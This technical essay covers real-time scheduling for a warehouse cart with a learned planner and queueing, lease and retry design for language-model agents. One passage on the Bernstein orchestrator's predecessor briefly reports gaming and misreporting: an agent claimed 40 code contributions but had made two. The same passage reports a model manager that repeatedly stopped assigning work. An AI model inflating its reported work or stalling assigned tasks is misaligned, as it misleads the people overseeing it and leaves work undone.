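Going from 100 to 120 ms requires 4 cm more space but prevents nine in ten stops, so a shop with room in its aisles would probably choose 120 ms. At 90 stops an hour, the staff would soon look for a way to switch the monitor off.

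The table assumes that after an overrun the planner restarts immediately on the newest snapshot. If it waited for its next regular start, any run longer than 40 ms would miss one start, and the plan in use would be 110 ms old before a new one arrived. The 100 ms time-out would then tolerate no more overrun than the 80 ms one.

To show that needless stops happen less than once an hour, the builder needs about 270,000 runs without one (the 3/n bound again), or three hours of driving. That calculation assumes overruns are independent, but they probably come in clusters, for instance when a processor gets hot and slows down, so the three hours should include a hot afternoon.

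The monitor can hang too, so the cart also has a watchdog timer, a hardware countdown that the monitor resets at the end of every check. If the countdown reaches zero, the hardware cuts the motor power and applies the brakes. With a 15 ms countdown, the cart begins to slow at most 65 ms after the last reset. A common mistake is to reset the watchdog from a separate timer routine, which may keep running after the check has hung. Even a correctly placed reset shows only that the monitor finished its check, and the result may still be wrong.

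### When a result is late

*Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) separates the choice of what to do with a computation that misses its deadline from the choice of what to send to the motors. The scheduler can kill the late computation, or let it continue into the next period and skip the run that would have started then. The motors can keep the last command or receive a zero command.

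If the scheduler kills a planner run at 40 ms, it discards a plan that may be nearly ready, and the replacement, computed from the next snapshot, arrives when the plan in use is 110 ms old. On the cart, it is usually better to let the run finish, though the scheduler still has to kill a run that has hung.

The motors keep their last command by default after a missed deadline, because the old value is still in the buffer. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) says that a control system can become unstable if this happens too often or too many times in a row. It also says that allowing some misses can improve control, presumably because the loop can then run faster than its worst-case execution time would permit. *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) uses a limit of at most k misses in n consecutive activations. The cart could, for example, keep its last motor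 command for one missed 10 ms tick and brake if it misses a second within the next ten ticks.

Sending zero works for the cart because zero speed means standing still, but it would not work for a drone, which has to keep its rotors turning to stay up. Black and colleagues' simulated tasks include balancing and catching under force control, where a robot cannot hold its position while it waits.

### Acting on the old plan while computing the next

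Following a stored plan is often better than repeating one command. Many robot models output a chunk, a sequence of future actions. In Black and colleagues' experiment, a chunk had 50 actions, enough for one second. The simplest robots execute part of a chunk, stop, and wait for the next. Others request the next chunk early and keep executing the old one until it arrives. If inference takes d control steps, the first d actions of the new chunk are out of date on arrival, so the robot skips them.

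The software must track exactly how much of the plan the robot has used. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) took a method for speeding up robots that pause between chunks and ran it without the pauses. Successes fell from 45 to 20 out of 50 attempts, then rose to 47 at the same speeds when the software added up the planned movements correctly.

Switching chunks partway through can also jerk the arm, for example if the old chunk goes left around an obstacle and the new one goes right. Black and colleagues address this with real-time chunking, in which the model generates the new chunk around the d old actions that the robot is certain to execute. The method also steers later actions towards the old chunk, more weakly the further ahead they are. Because the next delay is unknown, the software assumes it will be as long as the longest recent one.

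Black and colleagues tested delays of 0 to 4 control steps in simulation, with chunks of eight actions, and real-time chunking was the most robust as the delay grew. They then ran 480 attempts on a real robot across six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They added 0, 100 or 200 ms to the robot's normal delay, for totals of roughly 6, 11 and 16 steps. Real-time chunking completed as much work per unit of time at +200 ms as with no added delay, while the stop-and-wait robot got steadily slower. Two variants that averaged overlapping chunks shook the robot so badly at +100 and +200 ms that they triggered its protective stop.

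*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a successor, found less robustness and retrained the model itself. Training left the early part of each chunk out of the scoring, so the model learned to produce good later actions even when the earlier ones came from an old plan. The table gives success in simulation on 12 fast-moving tasks, again with chunks of eight.

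| Delay in control steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, switching to each new chunk as it arrives | 82.8% | 70.2% | 63.9% | 52.5% | 45.1% |
| Retrained model | 88.8% | 87.9% | 85.9% | 81.7% | 77.9% |

Wang and colleagues also used a real arm, with a total delay of 122 to 140 ms. On the hardest of three grasping tasks, which left about 1 cm of clearance in the gripper, the retrained model completed 81% of the stages on average, real-time chunking 75% and stop-and-wait 67%. With another 75 or 150 ms of delay, real-time chunking did much worse, although Black and colleagues had seen no loss. The two studies used different robots, models and tasks, and Wang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. They report that real-time chunking added 55 to 64 ms of computation on their equipment.

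Other results support them, however. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the original paper, reports that real-time chunking is limited at high delays. A version that simulates the delay during training did better in simulation at delays of two steps or more. On a real robot making espresso and building boxes, the two versions performed about equally, with total delays of 108 and 135 ms. Agouzoul tested delays of up to 20 steps on simulated household tasks. Success with real-time chunking fell from about 75% to 20%, and with no correction from about 61% to between 10 and 12%. A small extra network that corrected every action using the newest observation did best at long delays, with success falling from about 70% to 58%.

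The full robustness reported in the first paper therefore seems to depend on its robot and tasks, so a builder should measure success at the delays the machine will have in use. Agouzoul's delays were fixed within each test, so the results don't show what happens when the delay varies during a test.

The 100 ms time-out has to apply to a stored plan as well, because a one-second chunk would let the cart drive two metres without new sensor input. Chen lets the robot arm hold its position when a chunk runs out, and the equivalent on the cart is to brake.

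### Fixed input and output times

If a plan is ready after 28 ms on one run and 33 ms on another, the control task may read it at a different tick, and two runs on identical snapshots can produce different movements. Logical execution time prevents this by having each task read its inputs at a fixed start time and make its output available to other tasks at a fixed end time, "but no earlier" (*FTOS-Verify*, 2009), even if the task finished long before. Giotto, a programming language for control systems, works this way.

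On the cart, the planner would publish every plan exactly 40 ms after its snapshot. Plans in use would then be 40 to 80 ms old instead of 30 to 70. At top speed the cart travels 2 cm in the extra 10 ms, but an engineer can replay a logged run and see every plan take effect at the same tick as in the original run.

Lingua Franca, a newer language for coordinating programs, gives every event a logical time and processes events in that order, even if their messages arrive in a different order. The order can matter for safety. Teper and colleagues cite earlier work on self-driving software in which a car told to stop and then reverse could process the command to reverse before it had stopped.

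They ran an imitation of such software, with 24 components, twenty times for a minute each under ordinary ROS 2 and under Lingua Franca. Once the system had settled, the mean time from a laser-scanner reading to a vehicle command varied between runs from 2.8 to 87.4 ms with ordinary ROS 2, and from 100.8 to 100.9 ms with Lingua Franca. The longest times were almost the same, at 101.8 and 102.1 ms respectively. During start-up, ordinary ROS 2 took up to 1,455 ms, while Lingua Franca took at most 102.1 ms because it started its clock only once all the components had connected.

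A builder who must plan for the worst case therefore lost almost nothing by fixing the times, although the average reaction was slower. Much of that delay came from two 100 ms timers that started together, so each reading just missed the planning step and waited for the next. Lingua Franca lets the programmer offset the timers, which might have removed most of the wait. In a smaller test with two parallel paths of random length, a fixed delay of 25 ms raised the median latency from about 10 to 27 ms and cut its standard deviation from 2.4 ms to under 0.1 ms.

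The components in the 24-part system each did only about 0.2 ms of arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a slow, variable model. With such a model, the builder has to choose the fixed end time. If it is set to the longest latency observed, few plans are late, but every plan is old when it takes effect. If it is set to the mean, plans are fresher, but many are late. Lingua Franca can detect a late message and run code that warns, recovers or stops the program. *Exploration of Approaches for Robustness and Safety* (2025) describes Lingua Franca's deadlines as a maximum gap between logical and real time, with a handler that runs when the gap exceeds that maximum. On the cart, the handler could keep the old plan in use until that plan is 100 ms old and then brake.

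## Scheduling safety tasks ahead of inference

The cart's time-outs protect it only if the monitor runs every 5 ms. So far the planner has had its own processor, so it could not delay the monitor. Suppose a cheaper cart runs all three tasks on one processor core, with a smaller planning network. The monitor needs 1 ms of processor time every 5 ms, the control task 3 ms every 10 ms and the planner 12 ms every 40 ms, and each must finish before its next start. If the planner starts just before the monitor is due and nothing can interrupt it, the monitor misses two checks. The scheduler therefore has to suspend the planner mid-calculation, which is called preemption, and needs a rule for when to do so.

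### Fixed priorities and earliest deadlines

With fixed priorities, the builder ranks the tasks once, and the processor always runs the highest-ranked task that is ready to run. With earliest deadline first, the processor runs whichever waiting task has the nearest deadline, so the ranking changes over time.

In *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment* (1973), Liu and Layland proved that if any fixed ranking of tasks meets every deadline, then ranking them by frequency, with the most frequent first, does too. This rule ignores how important a task is, but that does no harm on the cart, because the most frequent task is also the one that prevents collisions.

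They also derived a quick test. A task with run time C and period T uses a fraction C/T of the processor, and the sum of these fractions is the utilisation, U. With the frequency ranking, m tasks are certain to meet their deadlines if U is at most m(2^(1/m) − 1). The bound is 0.78 for three tasks and falls towards 0.69 as the number of tasks grows. With earliest deadline first, the tasks meet their deadlines if and only if U is at most 1.

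The cart's utilisation is 1/5 + 3/10 + 12/40 = 0.80, just above the bound of 0.78, but the cart can still meet its deadlines. The 0.78 bound has to cover the worst combination of periods. When every period is a whole multiple of each shorter one, as with the cart's 5, 10 and 40 ms, the bound for fixed priorities also rises to 1.

Earliest deadline first can delay safety checks when there is too much work, although it looks like the better rule on these figures. If inference takes 30 ms instead of 12, utilisation rises to 1.25 and no rule can meet every deadline. With fixed priorities, only the planner is late. With earliest deadline first, if all three tasks start together and ties go to the more frequent task, the planner still has 10 ms of work left when its deadline passes at 40 ms. Its expired deadline is now the earliest, so it keeps the processor until 50 ms. The check that should have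 finished by 45 ms finishes at 51 ms. That is 15 ms after the previous check finished, the full length of the watchdog's countdown. The scheduler could kill the planner at its deadline instead, but with 30 ms of inference the cart would then never get a plan.

A builder can also combine the rules. Liu and Layland give the most frequent tasks fixed priorities and schedule the others by earliest deadline in the remaining time. In their example, three tasks have periods of 3, 4 and 5 time units, and the first two each run for 1 unit per period. The third can run for at most 1 unit per period with fixed priorities, 2 with the mixture and 2.08 with earliest deadline first. The mixture would suit a cart with several networks, since the scheduler could order the networks by deadline without ever letting them delay the monitor.

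These results assume that tasks are independent, arrive at regular intervals and take a constant time, or at least no more than a known maximum. Liu and Layland call regular arrival and constant run time their most important and least defensible assumptions. A planner that runs one fixed-size snapshot through one network has a fairly constant run time, but a language model's run time can vary widely because one answer may need 50 tokens and the next 5,000.

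### Response times on the cart

The exact method is response-time analysis, which calculates how long each task can take from the moment it is due until it finishes. The worst moment for a task is when all the higher-ranked tasks become due at the same time as it does, so an engineer only has to examine that case. Audsley, Burns and colleagues (1993), in *Applying New Scheduling Theory to Static Priority Pre-emptive Scheduling*, extended the method to tasks that delay each other by sharing resources. For task i, the formula is

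R_i = C_i + B_i + Σ ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ · C_j

R_i is the task's worst response time, and C_i is its worst-case run time. B_i is the longest time a lower-ranked task can block it, for example by holding a resource it needs. The sum covers every higher-ranked task j, with period T_j and run time C_j. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up, so ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ is the number of times task j can become due before task i finishes.

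R_i appears on both sides, so the engineer starts with a low guess and repeats the calculation until the answer stops changing. For the planner, with no blocking, the first guess is its own execution time, 12 ms. In 12 ms, the monitor becomes due three times and the control task twice, which gives 12 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 21 ms. In 21 ms, they become due five and three times, respectively, which gives 26 ms. The next two rounds both give 27 ms, so the planner always finishes within 27 ms.

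The table gives results for the normal cart and two faults. In the right-hand column, the planner locks the sensor snapshot for 8 ms so the data cannot change while it reads them, and nothing can interrupt it during that time. The monitor and the control task need the same snapshot.

| Task | Deadline | Normal | Inference takes 30 ms | Planner holds the snapshot for 8 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 5 ms | 1 ms | 1 ms | 9 ms, late |
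| Control | 10 ms | 4 ms | 4 ms | 14 ms, late |
| Planner | 40 ms | 27 ms | 60 ms, late | 27 ms |

When inference takes too long, the response times of the two safety-related tasks don't change, because the planner's run time does not appear in their formulas. The plan arrives after 60 ms and the next one at least 60 ms later, so the old plan exceeds the 100 ms time-out and the cart brakes. The network's run time can grow to 20 ms before any deadline is missed, because in 40 ms the monitor uses 8 ms and the control task 12 ms, which leaves 20 ms.

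The 8 ms lock is more dangerous, although the planner's own timing looks fine. The monitor can tolerate at most 4 ms of blocking (1 + 4 = 5) and the control task at most 5 ms. The planner can avoid the long block by copying the snapshot, which takes microseconds, and releasing the lock before inference begins. If the planner and the monitor share an accelerator that cannot stop partway through inference, the builder has to split the network into pieces that each run in less than 4 ms or take the monitor off the accelerator.

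A builder who looks only at processor load will not find this fault. Utilisation is 0.80 with the lock and 0.80 without it.

### Priority inversion on Mars Pathfinder

A lock can also delay an important task for much longer than any other task needs the lock. This happened on Mars Pathfinder, which landed on 4 July 1997 and began having complete computer resets a few days later. In *What really happened on Mars?*, Jones (1997) passed on an explanation from a conference talk. Eight days later Glenn Reeves, who had led the spacecraft's flight software team, circulated his own account, correcting several details.

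The computer exchanged data with its instruments over a shared connection in cycles of 125 ms. One task, bc_sched, set up the exchanges for the next cycle and had almost the highest priority. Another, bc_dist, distributed the data that had just arrived and had the third-highest priority. Each checked in every cycle that the other had finished. The task for the weather instrument had low priority, and several medium-priority tasks ranked between it and bc_dist.

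Most tasks read the incoming data from a double buffer in shared memory. The weather task instead received its data through a message pipe, and the operating system used a lock to protect a list belonging to that pipe. According to Reeves, the resets began when the weather task took the lock and medium-priority tasks interrupted it before it had finished releasing the lock. bc_dist then needed the lock to send new weather data and had to wait. The medium-priority tasks kept running because they outranked the weather task and did not need the lock. When bc_sched next ran, it detected that bc_dist had not finished, so it reset the computer.

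This is called priority inversion. A high-priority task waited for unrelated medium-priority work, and the delay depended on how much of that work there was. The reset did not lose data the spacecraft had already collected, but it ended the day's remaining activities.

*Priority inheritance protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) had already proposed a remedy, in which a task holding a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most important task waiting for it. Under this rule, the weather task would have run ahead of the medium-priority tasks until it released the lock. Pathfinder's operating system, VxWorks, offered priority inheritance as an option, but its supplier had left the option off in this part of the system to save time. Reeves writes that his team "just missed it", although they had switched it on for other critical locks.

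Engineers repeated the same activities on a laboratory replica and reproduced the reset in less than 18 hours. A recording tool they had deliberately left in the flight software made the cause obvious. They fixed the problem by changing one setting, but the setting affected every lock of this type, so they analysed and tested the side effects before sending the change to Mars.

The team had seen the problem before landing but could not reproduce it, and gave it lower priority than work on the landing software. Their tests had also assumed lower data rates than the spacecraft achieved. The fault occurred only when weather data coincided with a heavy load of medium-priority tasks, and a successful mission produced more of both. A learned component can create the same conditions if its run time grows with the complexity of the scene, because a crowded aisle then increases the processor load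 when the monitor is most needed.

Priority inheritance would not help the cart with its 8 ms lock. It removes the delay from unrelated tasks, but the monitor still has to wait until the planner releases the snapshot. Waits for several locks can also add up. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky's other method, the priority ceiling protocol, limits the wait to a single critical section, a stretch of code that runs while holding a lock. An engineer can then use the duration of the longest critical section as B in the formula.

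### Time limits for code that nobody can fully verify

Response-time analysis needs a worst-case run time for every task, which a builder can seldom calculate for a neural network. In *Preemptive Scheduling of Multi-Criticality Systems with Varying Degrees of Execution Time Assurance*, Vestal (2007) conjectured that the more certain an engineer must be of a time limit, the longer that limit becomes. The longest time seen in ordinary tests may be good enough for a cabin display. A flight control task needs special tests or an analysis of the code, which give a longer limit. If the engineer uses the most cautious limit for every task, much of the processor's time goes unused.

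Vestal instead gives each task several run times, one for each level of assurance, an approach that began mixed-criticality scheduling. Aviation software standards use levels from A, where a fault might destroy the aircraft, to D, where it would at worst cause inconvenience. The formula stays the same, but the engineer checks a level-A task using the level-A times for everything that can delay it, and a level-C task using the less cautious level-C times.

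The method can change which task should come first. In Vestal's example, a level-B task runs every 2 ms and takes 1 ms by ordinary evidence, but may take 2 ms by the most cautious estimate. A level-A task takes 1 ms every 4 ms. If the level-B task were a network that adjusts motor current and the level-A task a safety check, ranking by frequency would put the network first. If the network then took 2 ms each time, it would use the whole processor and the check would never run. With the check first, the check finishes in 1 ms and the network, taking its ordinary 1 ms, finishes at 2 ms, so both are on time. Another solution is to split the check into slices of 0.5 ms every 2 ms, so that it runs as often as the network, and to break the tie in the check's favor.

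A cautious time limit for the network is hard to justify if nobody can rule out an endless loop in its code. Vestal's solution, already normal practice in avionics, is for the operating system to stop any task that has used up its time. A learned component can therefore have a reliable time limit even if nobody has verified it. If a task finishes early, other tasks can use the remaining time.

Vestal tested the idea on data from three avionics systems built with enforced limits. On average, the limits were 21%, 34% and 72% longer than the longest run times engineers had measured. He measured the benefit by the factor by which all run times could grow before a task missed its deadline. The new analysis alone raised that factor by 11% over ordinary analysis in one system, and the new analysis combined with slicing raised it by 42% and 59% in the other two. Vestal describes the results as suggestive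 but not conclusive, because the original teams had not recorded run times by level and he had to assign them afterwards.

Graydon and Bate, in *Safety Assurance Driven Problem Formulation for Mixed-Criticality Scheduling*, criticise the research that followed, partly because it uses "criticality" to mean several different things. The meaning matters in later versions of the method, which guarantee only the more critical tasks once tasks exceed their optimistic run times. The warehouse operator may consider the planner the most important software, since nothing moves without it, while a safety engineer would let the scheduler drop it. Dropping it is safe only because the cart can simply brake.

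### Separate processors that share a memory

The most reliable way to protect the monitor is to run it on a small separate processor with its own memory, although this adds the cost of an extra part. The planner can then overrun, crash or fill its memory without taking time from the monitor.

A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, is a cheaper alternative. It can reserve processor cores and areas of memory for each virtual machine, so the planner and its large, frequently updated software can run in one and the monitor in another. But reserving a core and an area of memory does not reserve the connection between them, so even a core with few tasks can still be slowed by waiting for data.

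*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured this effect on an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a small computer whose CPU and GPU share one memory. Typical robot tasks, such as mapping nearby obstacles and estimating distances from two cameras, ran on the CPU while a language model generated text on the GPU. The tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as they did without the model. On a server whose GPU has separate memory, the model did not slow them. On the DGX Spark, a program that could read 30 GB/s from memory when running alone read only 6.6 GB/s alongside the model. A GPU sends thousands of memory requests at once, and the few from the robot tasks have to compete with them. Ranking CPU tasks by priority cannot correct this, because the delay occurs in the memory.

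Some systems can reserve memory bandwidth. MemGuard (2013) gives each processor core a budget of memory accesses, and some Arm processors have a built-in feature, MPAM, for dividing the memory system. The firmware on the machine Zhang and Ma tested did not enable MPAM and offered no way to count traffic at the memory controller, so a builder should check for these features before choosing a computer.

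Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, controls the GPU's work instead. It relies on each layer of a language model reading a known amount of data. For each robot task, it fits a straight line to recent runs to estimate how long the task takes without interference and how much delay each gigabyte moved by the GPU adds. Suppose a task takes 20 ms alone, has a deadline of 30 ms and is delayed by 4 ms per gigabyte. The GPU may then move 2.5 GB during that task, enough for six layers of a model that reads 0.39 GB per layer. Ripple also subtracts a safety margin, releases the allowance gradually and always sets it according to the robot task with the least room.

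In the main test, three robot tasks ran ten times a second alongside a language model and a second model that interpreted a camera image every 5 s. Each robot task's deadline was 1.5 times its 99th-percentile response time with both models idle. The table gives the worst-affected task's miss rate with these deadlines and with deadlines of twice that response time.

| Method | Missed at 1.5 times | Missed at 2 times | Tokens per second |
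|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 99.72% | 17.27% | 9.55 |
| Pause both models whenever a robot task runs | 84.20% | 1.08% | 8.03 |
| Block the GPU with a dummy program | 21.50% | 0.02% | 6.16 |
| Ripple | 0.78% | 0.08% | 7.00 and 8.44 |

Pausing the models failed at the tighter deadline because of blocking, as the pause took effect only after the model finished its current pass through the network. A pass took about 70 ms for the language model and 285 ms for a camera image, while the robot tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms. Ripple stops between layers, which take 2 to 8 ms each in the language model. With looser deadlines, the simple pause was good enough in this test, though with a larger language model it still missed 12.6% of deadlines.

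Ripple is designed to keep missed deadlines below 2%, and it did so in two one-hour runs, but it does not guarantee this. When a program Ripple did not control copied data on the GPU for three seconds, the robot tasks missed between 3.2% and 3.7% of their deadlines over the test, and 4 of 40 camera images were late. A miss rate of 0.78% is reasonable for updating an obstacle map, but the cart's monitor runs 200 times a second and would miss about three checks every two seconds at that rate. Ripple also has more than 16,000 lines of Python, far too many to verify as Anderson required of the reference monitor. It can keep perception and planning on schedule, but the monitor still belongs on separate hardware.

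### Several networks on one graphics processor

A cart might also run two networks on one GPU, one that recognises people and one that reads shelf labels. Reading labels should never delay recognising a person, but a GPU does not normally stop a network partway through, so a high-priority network may have to wait for a low-priority one to finish.

*DARIS* (Babaei, 2025) divides each network into a few stages and, after each stage, chooses which network runs next. High-priority work always goes first. Within a priority level, a network's last stage comes before earlier ones, a network that is behind schedule moves up, and the remaining stages run in order of deadline. Run times on a shared GPU vary too much for a worst-case estimate to be useful, so DARIS estimates each stage's run time as the longest of its last five runs.

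In tests with three image networks, requests were about 150% of the GPU's capacity, with two low-priority tasks for every high-priority one. No high-priority job missed its deadline. At the settings with the highest output, low-priority jobs missed about 2% of their deadlines for two of the networks and 0.25% for the third. Without the stages, one of the networks missed 5.5% of its high-priority deadlines and 22.5% of its low-priority ones, and output fell by a third. With stages but no distinction between the priorities, both groups missed 2.5%.

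The low-priority figures overstate how good the service was, because they count only the jobs that DARIS accepted. Its admission test rejects a low-priority job if the GPU has no capacity left. For one network, the tasks requested 1,530 jobs a second and the GPU completed at most 1,158. If every rejected job was low-priority, more than a third of the low-priority jobs never ran. This may be acceptable for shelf labels, which the cart can read on its next trip, but a builder should ask for the rejection rate as well as the miss rate.

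Babaei reports that high-priority jobs can still miss their deadlines. These jobs normally skip the admission test, and their misses rose sharply when they alone exceeded the GPU's capacity. Applying the test to them too brought misses back to zero, but some of them then did not run at all. Babaei recommends keeping high-priority work below half of the GPU's full load. On the cart, a rejected request to look for people has the same effect as a late answer, so the time-out has to cover both.

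## Queueing, retrying and resuming work for language-model agents

The refund agent's jobs take seconds or days instead of milliseconds, so its scheduler seldom needs to interrupt anything. The harder problem is that a job can outlast the program that started it, because the job may wait for a model, a payment service or a colleague's approval, and the program can crash at any point. The code around the agent therefore needs a queue to decide whose work goes first, and a record of each job so that another program can finish it.

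### From arrival to completion

When an email arrives, code checks whether to admit it as a job. It discards duplicate emails, and if the queue is longer than the shop can clear in a day, it may send the customer to a web form instead. An admitted job gets an identifier, a priority class, a deadline and a budget, all of which the code saves before anything else happens. The scheduler then dispatches the job to a free worker, a process that runs the agent on one job at a time.

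The worker holds the job under a lease, a claim that expires unless the worker keeps renewing it. If the worker crashes, the lease runs out and the scheduler gives the job to another worker. Suppose jobs average 30 s and their lengths are exponentially distributed, so most are short and a few are long. With a fixed lease of 90 s, about 5% of healthy jobs (e⁻³) would outlast it, and a second worker would start on them. A 30 s lease that the worker renews every 10 s works better. As with the cart's watchdog, a renewal shows only that some code is still running, so each job also needs an overall time limit.

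A worker that freezes for a minute may resume after another worker has taken over its job. To prevent both from changing the record, the scheduler gives every new lease a higher number, and the database rejects any change that carries an older number. This protects the shop's own records, but not those of an outside payment service, which doesn't check lease numbers.

Bernstein, a program that runs teams of coding agents, schedules their work with ordinary Python code that never calls a language model, according to the project's own account, *Why Deterministic Orchestration*. In a single repeating loop, the code fetches the open tasks, groups them by role, picks the highest-priority batch for each role that needs more agents, and starts a short-lived agent on one to three tasks. It also removes crashed agents and retries stalled tasks. When an agent reports that it has finished, the code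 looks for concrete evidence, such as a passing test suite, and returns the task to the queue if it finds none.

In Bernstein's predecessor, a model managed 12 agents. Over about 47 hours, the manager repeatedly stopped handing out work until a person stepped in, although its prompt contained 350 lines of instructions against this. Only about three of the agents did real work, and one claimed 40 code contributions but had made two. The developers call this an anecdote and published no raw data. The redesign replaced the model manager with code and, at the same time, replaced the long-running agents with short-lived ones. The developers blame the stalls on long sessions, so a model manager that started afresh for every decision might have done much better. They also acknowledge that their scheduler needs clear task descriptions in advance and can't revise a plan when an agent finds that it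 was wrong.

Code must also record correctly how a job ended. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the logs of 184 failed runs from a public collection. One hand-built team of agents produced 58 of those runs. In 26 of the 58, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding code then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A refund agent with this fault could send a customer an invented reply and count the job as completed.

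### Priority classes and waiting times

Suppose the shop has one worker, jobs arrive at random, and their lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 s. Urgent jobs, such as complaints about a double charge, keep the worker busy 20% of the time, and routine jobs 60%. On average, 24 urgent and 72 routine jobs arrive each hour.

A new job finds the worker busy with probability 0.8. An exponential job has another 30 s to run on average, however long it has already been running. The mean wait for the job in progress is therefore W₀ = 0.8 × 30 = 24 s. In first-come order, the new job also waits for everything already in the queue. If W is the mean wait and ρ the total load, the queue holds ρW seconds of work on average. So W = W₀ + ρW, which gives

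W = W₀ / (1 − ρ) = 24 / 0.2 = 120 s

With non-preemptive priority, the worker finishes its current job and then takes the oldest urgent job, or the oldest routine job if there are no urgent ones. This suits model calls, since stopping one halfway wastes the tokens it has already used. With ρ₁ as the urgent load and ρ₂ as the routine load, the mean waits are

W₁ = W₀ / (1 − ρ₁) = 24 / 0.8 = 30 s for urgent jobs

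W₂ = W₀ / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)) = 24 / (0.8 × 0.2) = 150 s for routine jobs

Routine jobs have the extra factor because urgent jobs that arrive while they wait go ahead of them. The average over all jobs is still 120 s. The table shows the effect of increasing the urgent load while the routine load stays at 0.6.

| Urgent load | Urgent jobs an hour | First-come order | Urgent, with priority | Routine, with priority |
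|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 24 | 120 s | 30 s | 150 s |
| 0.30 | 36 | 270 s | 39 s | 386 s |
| 0.35 | 42 | 570 s | 44 s | 877 s |

In the last row, routine jobs wait about 15 minutes, while urgent jobs wait only 14 s longer than in the first row. At an urgent load of 0.4, the worker has no spare time and the routine queue grows without limit. Urgent jobs still wait only about 50 s, so an operator who tracks only those jobs would miss the backlog.

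Starvation occurs when newer, higher-priority jobs keep overtaking a waiting job. The usual remedy is ageing, which raises a job's priority as it waits. A simple form of ageing treats every urgent job as if it had arrived ten minutes earlier, then takes jobs in order of adjusted arrival time. Once a routine job has waited ten minutes, no newly arriving urgent job can overtake it. Ageing adds no capacity. With an urgent load of 0.35, the average wait over all jobs remains 570 s, so routine jobs wait less only if urgent jobs wait longer. To reduce the average wait, the shop needs to add a second worker or admit fewer jobs.

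Waits also depend on how much job lengths vary. In general, W₀ is half the arrival rate multiplied by the mean of the squared job length, so a few very long jobs can make waits much longer. If the mean stayed at 30 s but the standard deviation doubled to 60 s, every wait in the table would be 2.5 times as long. An agent that occasionally loops for ten minutes therefore delays other jobs, even if it eventually succeeds.

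### Sharing a provider's rate limit

Adding workers helps only until the shop reaches its model provider's rate limit. OpenAI, for example, limits both requests and tokens per minute. It can apply these limits to a whole organisation, so one team's agents may use up another team's allowance. If the limit is 20 requests a minute and each request takes 30 s, ten requests in progress use all of it. A concurrency cap of ten stops the shop from sending requests that the provider would refuse.

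Many programs respond to a refusal with exponential backoff, waiting before they try again and doubling the wait after each further refusal. Each agent does this without information about how many others are waiting. A shared dispatcher can instead use a token bucket, a counter that refills at the permitted rate and drops by the amount each request uses. The dispatcher needs one bucket for requests and another for model tokens, and it must estimate how many tokens each answer will use.

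*DAG-Aware Request Scheduling for LLM Agent Workloads Under External Rate Limits*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Yalcinkaya, Henriksson and De, compared ways of ordering requests in such a dispatcher. Each of 30 sessions made 11 calls to a real OpenAI model. One call made a plan, five analysts worked in parallel, one call combined their results, three reviewers worked in parallel, and one call wrote the final version. Each parallel stage lasted until its slowest call finished, and only then could the next stage start.

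The scheduler gave each request a priority of 1/n, where n was the number of calls its session still had outstanding. Requests from five analysts started at 0.2 each, and the priority of the last one rose to 1 as the others finished. The table gives times in seconds under artificial limits. The last two columns show the time within which 95% of sessions finished.

| Scarce resource and arrivals | Mean, separate backoff | Mean, first come | Mean, 1/n priority | 95%, first come | 95%, 1/n priority |
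|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, steady | 745 | 729 | 479 | 831 | 828 |
| Requests, in bursts | 601 | 648 | 421 | 800 | 710 |
| Tokens, steady | 897 | 826 | 647 | 1,114 | 1,085 |
| Tokens, in bursts | 870 | 720 | 594 | 954 | 1,000 |

The priority rule shortened the mean session by 18% to 35% compared with first-come order, but the slowest sessions gained much less and in one case took longer. This is expected because the rule changes the order of requests but not the capacity. At 20 requests a minute, 330 requests take about 16 minutes in any order, so the scheduler can finish some sessions early but can't make the last one finish much sooner. None of the schedulers used ageing. The last two columns are the relevant ones for a shop that promises every customer an answer within a certain time.

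The rule's benefit also depended on queue length. With OpenAI's normal limits and 200 sessions, the rule cut the mean by 15% when sessions arrived in bursts and by 9% when one arrived every 0.1 s. At one every 0.25 s, the queue stayed short and first-come order was slightly faster, at 94 s against 99 s. Yalcinkaya and colleagues also tried skipping any request that seemed too large for the remaining token allowance. When tokens were scarce, this made sessions about 45% longer than under the plain priority rule, because the program overestimated token use by about 31% and skipped requests that would have fitted. They report one run for each combination, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

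### Budgets and nested retries

A rate limit restricts how fast an agent works but not how much it uses in total, so each job needs its own limits on tokens, money and elapsed time. Token use grows quadratically with the number of steps because each call includes the conversation so far, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes for tests of coding agents. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, an agent reads 55,000 tokens in total over ten turns and 820,000 over forty.

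Epoch AI's test software limits a model to 2 million uncached tokens and 20 million cached reads. It checks usage after each turn, and a model that has exceeded either limit must submit whatever it has. The last turn can therefore overshoot, which is fine for a test but less so for a limit on spending. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a design for protecting agents against attacks that exhaust their resources, instead reserves credit before a call and settles the actual use afterwards. Recovery draws on a separate pool of credit, has a maximum number of attempts and must still meet the original deadline. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) also sets separate recovery limits for attempts, delay, cost and depth.

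A job-wide limit matters because retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. Suppose the queue, the agent's step, the model provider's client library and the network library each make up to three attempts, with each layer calling the next. If the provider is down, one email causes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls. If each call times out after 30 s, the job occupies a worker for more than 40 minutes.

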